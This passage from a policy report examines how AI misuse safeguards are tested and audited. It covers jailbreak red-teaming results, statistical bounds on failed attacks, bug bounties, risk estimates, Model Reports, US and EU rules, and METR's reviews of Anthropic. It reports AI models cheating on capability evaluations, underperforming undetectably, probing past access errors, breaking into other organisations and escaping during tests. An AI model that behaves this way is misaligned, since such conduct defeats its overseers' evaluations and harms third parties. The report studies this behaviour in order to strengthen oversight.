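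The result also doesn't apply to every system or every kind of harm. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic attacks that anyone could look up broke some recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight systems were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

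More capable models were not necessarily better at resisting attacks. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. AISI attributes the differences in success rates mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

#### The results from 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes expert time harder to use as a measure, because a method may take a specialist months to develop but then need little attention each time it runs. Testers should also report computing costs, the number of requests, and how many accounts the provider would have banned.

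By May, AISI's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The 7 hours in the Trends Report was for a different system and a different harm, so the two figures don't show a trend.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures in dollars how much it costs attackers to break a model's safeguards. In July, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

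FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not contradict AISI's discovery of universal cyber jailbreaks before launch. AISI knew more about the safeguards than an outsider would, and OpenAI may since have fixed some of the weaknesses. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists a low-budget attacker much better than it resists a well-informed expert. The gap between the four models still matters, because a criminal could choose any of them.

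Testing also shows developers which weaknesses to fix, so a provider that looks only at the final time loses much of the benefit. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate *p* may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

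(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get through.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 300 might consist of 30 ideas, each tried in 10 wordings. If the wordings of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains less information than it seems to. A standard correction is

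*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of attempts per idea and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55 and the upper bound rises to about 5%. With *ρ* = 1, they are worth only 30 and the bound is nearly 10%. When no attempt has succeeded, the results give no estimate of *ρ*, so the testers have to assume a value and should state it.

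The correction cannot solve the larger problem that attackers adapt. The bound describes the average attack of the kind tested, but an attacker keeps searching for the best one and then uses it repeatedly. In AISI's second test, a report written after six hours would have recorded no universal jailbreak, but the expert found one about an hour later.

The same calculation works for hours of searching. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier system without finding a full universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one were the same in every hour, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be one per 580 hours. But testers learn as they go, so the true rate may well rise, and someone with a new method could find one much faster.

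Results also depend on whether the tester counts single attempts or repeated ones. Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or email redirect an agent. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks per query. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's rate applied to 15 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The remaining difference may be due to the two tests using different attacks. A provider that reports only the per-query rate makes a persistent attacker seem much less likely to succeed.

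### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. This brings in people with different skills and habits, and the company pays mainly for results. The Code lists competitive bounties as a way to test the security of publicly reachable systems, and AISI's principles mention bounty platforms as a source of evidence about misuse safeguards. One example is Anthropic's prize of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

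An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because few good attackers may have tried to win it. An expert who estimates a 2% chance of winning $15,000 expects to earn $300 on average, which may pay for only a few hours' work. A provider should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what counted as a win.

A developer that offers a prize also competes with other buyers. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a lone attacker might pay. The developer can then use the price to track how strong its safeguards are. But a reliable buyer encourages people to produce more jailbreaks, and a seller can sell the same one twice.

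Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than most software bugs. A patch can remove a faulty line of code, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to similar ones. The provider should pay for variations that still work after a repair, since these show that the underlying weakness remains.

### Turning attacker effort into a risk estimate

Seven hours of expert time suggests stronger safeguards than 10 minutes, but neither figure is enough to tell whether the model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues offer one way to relate such results to a release decision. Their hypothetical developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk from amateur attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, below a chosen threshold.

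The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole process of causing the harm. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered over time. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves the account open, so that they keep looking for jailbreaks instead of opening new accounts. It then adds the time a separate team needed to get round the identity checks to that tester's total.

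The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for one with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

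In this calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. Without them, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With them, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting round the safeguards.

#### A worked example

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack. Each needs 90 answers and can ask for three a day, so an unprotected model would supply them all in 30 days. Suppose also that 40% of attackers are willing to work that long, and that someone with all the answers has a 10% chance of success. That gives 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 successful attacks a year.

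Now suppose the safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of attackers would keep going for 90 days. The expected number of successful attacks falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year. If 0.05 attacks a year would succeed without any AI, the safeguards cut the risk the model adds from 0.75 to 0.05 successful attacks a year.

This estimate depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If 15% of them would keep going for 90 days, the added risk is 0.25 attacks a year, five times as high. No red team can measure that share, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement.

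The example also shows that a large increase in expert time, such as the 40-fold increase, may reduce risk only slightly unless account bans, fast repairs and identity checks add further delay. A universal jailbreak takes time to find, but after that each answer takes almost no effort. If an amateur needed ten times as long as AISI's expert, the search would take about 70 hours, or nine working days. That would add less than two weeks to a 30-day project, far short of the 60 days assumed above. If the attacker could copy the jailbreak from a forum, it would add almost no time.

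#### From the estimate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In the published example, the top claim is that the model does not raise a particular class of risk above the threshold. It depends on several smaller claims:

- The model could raise the risk that much only by helping amateurs along the route that the developer tested.
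- The tests and estimates are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.
- The developer keeps testing after release and corrects any problem within a month, before the risk passes the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place.

This structure lets a reviewer find and challenge the weakest claim. Much of the evidence listed in the example is just "expert assessment", which a reviewer could question.

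To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers needed that long to use the answers. That delay may be reasonable for a slow project such as developing a pathogen, but it would be much too long for a cyberattack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and leave fast-moving threats to later work.

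They also call their risk model a "toy" with very uncertain inputs. Its estimates are too imprecise to quote to two decimal places, and it is probably most useful for comparing options, for example whether stricter identity checks would reduce the risk more than a better filter.

### Why good results can mislead

Staff who test their own company's product may want it to pass, especially if they own shares. Clymer and colleagues want testers who earn large rewards for breaking the safeguards and have no stake in the company. But insiders can be better attackers. During Astra's testing, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI let them see which part of the system had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own team, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits. The outside firms'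 failure is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it appears. The firms' result also depends on OpenAI's definition of a serious jailbreak, which has to get past the rules and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

#### Models that recognise tests or cheat

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, or it may hide a dangerous ability. As of December 2025, AISI had not seen a model deliberately underperform in its tests without being told to, but its methods for detecting this worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. This finding weakens one piece of evidence in the 2025 safety case, which was that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

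Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing such results with what monitors find after release is a useful check, but employees' tasks are not typical of customers' tasks.

Cheating can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that steals the answer looks more skilled at the intended task than it is, though stealing the answer may reveal a different dangerous skill. Testers therefore need to examine what the model did as well as its score.

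Tests of monitors have a related weakness, because somebody has to decide how the simulated attacker behaves. A monitor tested against clumsy attacks will look reliable. In November, AISI published a case study in which the choice of attack strategy could make such a test misleading. A provider should report the catch rate for the most effective attack strategy it found, as well as the average.

#### Results that expire or don't transfer

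A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, on one date. The provider should retest after each change and also on a fixed schedule, since attackers improve even if the product stays the same. For a model near the frontier, a test from six months ago may predate the best tools attackers now have.

Success in one area is also poor evidence of success in another. AISI's figures for biological misuse show that a system can resist experts for hours on one subject and fail within minutes on others. The same applies to a model's own behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get round a second model that had blocked one of its actions. But when it met an access error or a warning in its working environment, it looked for a way past in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but a provider that had run only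 the first test might have concluded that Astra always respects restrictions.

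## Reporting the evidence and having outsiders judge it

Most people who rely on a provider's tests never see them run, so they have to judge the controls from documents, most of which the provider writes. The EU requires a detailed Model Report, while US states and the White House require less detail but are starting to bring in outside auditors.

### What goes into a Model Report

The provider must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the provider must first send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The provider may redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

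Samwald and colleagues list the contents over several pages. The table gives the main parts, with a question to ask about each.

| Part | What the provider must supply | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, and how the company made the decision | Does the argument still work if one control fails? |
| Conditions for failure | Foreseeable events that would undermine those reasons | Could an outsider tell that the event had happened? |
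| Risk estimates | The risk with controls in place, compared with the risk from the fully elicited model | Do both estimates assume the same attacker? |
| Test results | All results that bear on the risk, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Did the model really attempt the task, and was the scoring right? |
| Controls | Every safety and security mitigation, and the limits of the safety ones | Where does the control not run? |
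| Outside reviews | Available reports from evaluators and security reviewers, and why the provider chose those evaluators | What could the reviewers see, and who controlled their text? |
| Plans | How the provider will develop the model over the next six months | Will the changes make the tests out of date? |

The conditions for failure matter because the provider may have to update the report when one occurs. The provider can always argue that "a significant change in the risk landscape" hasn't happened yet, but it is much harder to argue about whether there has been "a universal jailbreak that we cannot fix within 48 hours".

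Five random samples are enough to spot a test that went badly wrong, for instance because the model refused most of the questions, but they will probably miss rare behaviour. If the model cheats in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that five samples include one of those runs, and a reader would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so when checking for rare behaviour.

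The provider can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if the model hasn't changed, if the provider will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The first exception is a little generous because attacks keep improving, but the provider must still update the report if a new attack materially undermines the report's reasoning.

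The public sees much less. The provider has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It must keep more detailed records for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

### One control, described twice

Suppose the provider relies on a filter to stop a criminal from getting the exploit used in the hospital attack. Here is a weak entry for that filter:

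> Our state-of-the-art classifiers monitor inputs and outputs for malicious cyber activity and block over 99% of harmful requests. External experts tested them extensively before launch. We improve them continuously.

An adequate entry, with invented figures, might read:

> The filter should stop a person with basic IT skills, four weeks and €5,000 from getting a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in server software. It checks every exchange in our app and API. It does not run on one partner's cloud, so we offer only a weaker model there. We mixed 1,000 new harmful exchanges into ordinary traffic, and the filter caught 950 of them (95% confidence interval 93.5% to 96.2%). At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.05% of 2 million harmless conversations. Without safeguards, the model wrote working exploits for 31 of 40 test flaws. With safeguards on, outside testers with the budget above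 got exploits for 2 of the 40, both by splitting the work across several accounts. We now link accounts by device and payment details. New testers who had not seen this fix got none, which is still consistent with a success rate of up to 7%. Split tasks remain the filter's main weakness. We will reassess if the weekly catch rate falls below 90%, if a universal jailbreak goes unfixed for more than 48 hours, or if anyone traces a real attack to the model.

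The weak entry contains almost nothing that the AI Office could prove wrong. The 99% might have been measured on crude requests that the provider wrote itself, and the entry gives no false-positive rate to compare it with. "External experts" could mean one contractor hired for an afternoon.

The adequate entry specifies the attacker, gives the risk with and without safeguards, and states where the filter doesn't run, though its lower catch rate and two successful attacks make it look worse at first. The AI Office could repeat the test. It could also decide that a possible 7% success rate is too high, even though the control is adequately described.

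A report on a safeguard can easily leave out which conversations the safeguard covers. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A report that gave only the classifiers' accuracy could have been correct for all eleven months without revealing the gap.

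### What US rules ask for

| Rule | Start | Who it covers | What the company must do | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
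| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's | Every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. The difference is greater for the largest developers, because the American limits don't rise with revenue.

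Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first of these audits will come two years after California's law took effect. Until then, readers will often have only a developer's word that it followed its published framework.

The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no fine under it. Its timetable is faster than Illinois's, but according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for companies to hire their auditors. The first contracts may therefore have to leave open what the auditor will check.

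### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, a voluntary document that serves much the same purpose as a Model Report. This review is the best recent example of an outsider checking a company's report.

One part concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to build controls before the next dangerous ability arrives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2.

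METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair because, although Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the speed-up was still some way below two.

METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the danger itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what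 it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

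METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. But growth in benchmark scores is not the same as the speed of research, so it remains uncertain whether Anthropic's factor was above or below 2, even after months of unusually good access.

#### The evidence readers cannot see

METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something, and to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important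 evidence it could and could not discuss.

So readers know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's interpretation of it. This is a serious limit, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for redacting is good, since a competitor could use research results without stealing any weights. But Anthropic could also use its right to redact to hide something embarrassing, and readers could not tell. A second group of experts could read the full evidence in confidence and state publicly whether they agree with METR.

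#### What "independent review" can mean

METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the term covers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had API access for ten business days, half the 20 days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR called its assessment preliminary. It had similar access for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

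| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Company information and ten business days of API access | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report alone | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public facts; redacted most of the key evidence |
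| Mythos 5.2, November | API access and some company information | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |

The reviewers whose report had no redactions had the least access, so a lack of redactions is not evidence of a thorough review. Readers should check the statement about access before they read the conclusions.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator can demand evidence that an evaluator can only ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public in October, according to Constantin. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests sent under the Act covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

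The Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. These are good questions, because readers can learn little from a polished account of one incident about how many others a company has had. Members of the Commission's scientific panel had warned in October that many incidents may go unreported.

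The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

The AI Office also needs access to the models. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office may also be unsure whether its right to access under Article 92 covers unreleased models.

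### Does the Act reach testing before release?

The companies' agents broke into other organisations during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)), and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)).

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the question. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act's definitions support him. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market.

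An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should regulate such tests, but is weaker as a legal argument. An escaped model has affected the market, but the company did not place it on the market. If the duty to assess risks did not apply during the test, it is hard to see how the company broke that duty by testing badly.

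Pistillo (2025) argues more broadly for the Commission's side in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union", and its definition of an AI system is not limited to systems with outside users. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal use unless a company built and used the model solely for scientific research.

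This helps the Commission less than it first appears, because Article 55 covers models placed on the market, while "own use" concerns systems. Recital 97 of the Act partly addresses this difference by treating a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's agents obtained private data, so the company might struggle to rely on that exception. But recitals only guide interpretation, and a court could give more weight to the plain words of Article 2(8).

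The Commission's case is stronger for a model that a company later releases. The Code's signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout development, including before release, and an escape during testing is relevant to the full assessment they must complete before launch. The case is weakest for a research model that never goes on sale, and such a model accounted for most of the activity in OpenAI's incident.

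California avoided much of this dispute by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. According to Huxiu, Illinois's law explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment. The EU could settle the question by amending the Act in the same way.

### How much an outside judgement is worth

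The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free computing. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access, and a paid auditor could also lose its fee. One remedy is to have a regulator choose the auditor and the company pay into a common fund.

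Finding people with the right skills is harder. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one question at one company. Examining four risks at all six Accord companies in the same depth would take about 660 person-weeks, or 15 people working full-time for a year. That is affordable, but as a group they would need to understand virology, hacking, model training and security. The companies compete to hire the same specialists. An ordinary auditing firm could check whether staff completed their training, but might not notice that a test had given the model too little time.

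The Code separates the question of whether a company followed its safety framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. An audit can easily blur the two. The first is easier to answer, so auditors may spend most of their time on it. A company could then pass every year by keeping modest promises, and passing would give it a reason not to make harder ones.

Some in Europe are already concerned that AI providers will comply with the rules only on paper. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups and several researchers warned that the most demanding EU duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results itself.

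Voluntary reports have some value. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected little from them but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed mistakes it did not have to disclose. If regulators punish admitted mistakes more harshly than hidden ones, companies will be less candid in their reports. Regulators can reduce that risk by lowering fines for companies that disclose mistakes promptly and raising fines for those that conceal them.

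An auditor can also test a company's controls directly instead of relying entirely on what the company chooses to report. At Anthropic, the gap affecting the contractors' conversations would probably have been found within a day if someone had sent a harmless test request, which the classifiers should have blocked, through each route to the model. The auditor should pick the routes and the date, and the company should learn of the test only afterwards.
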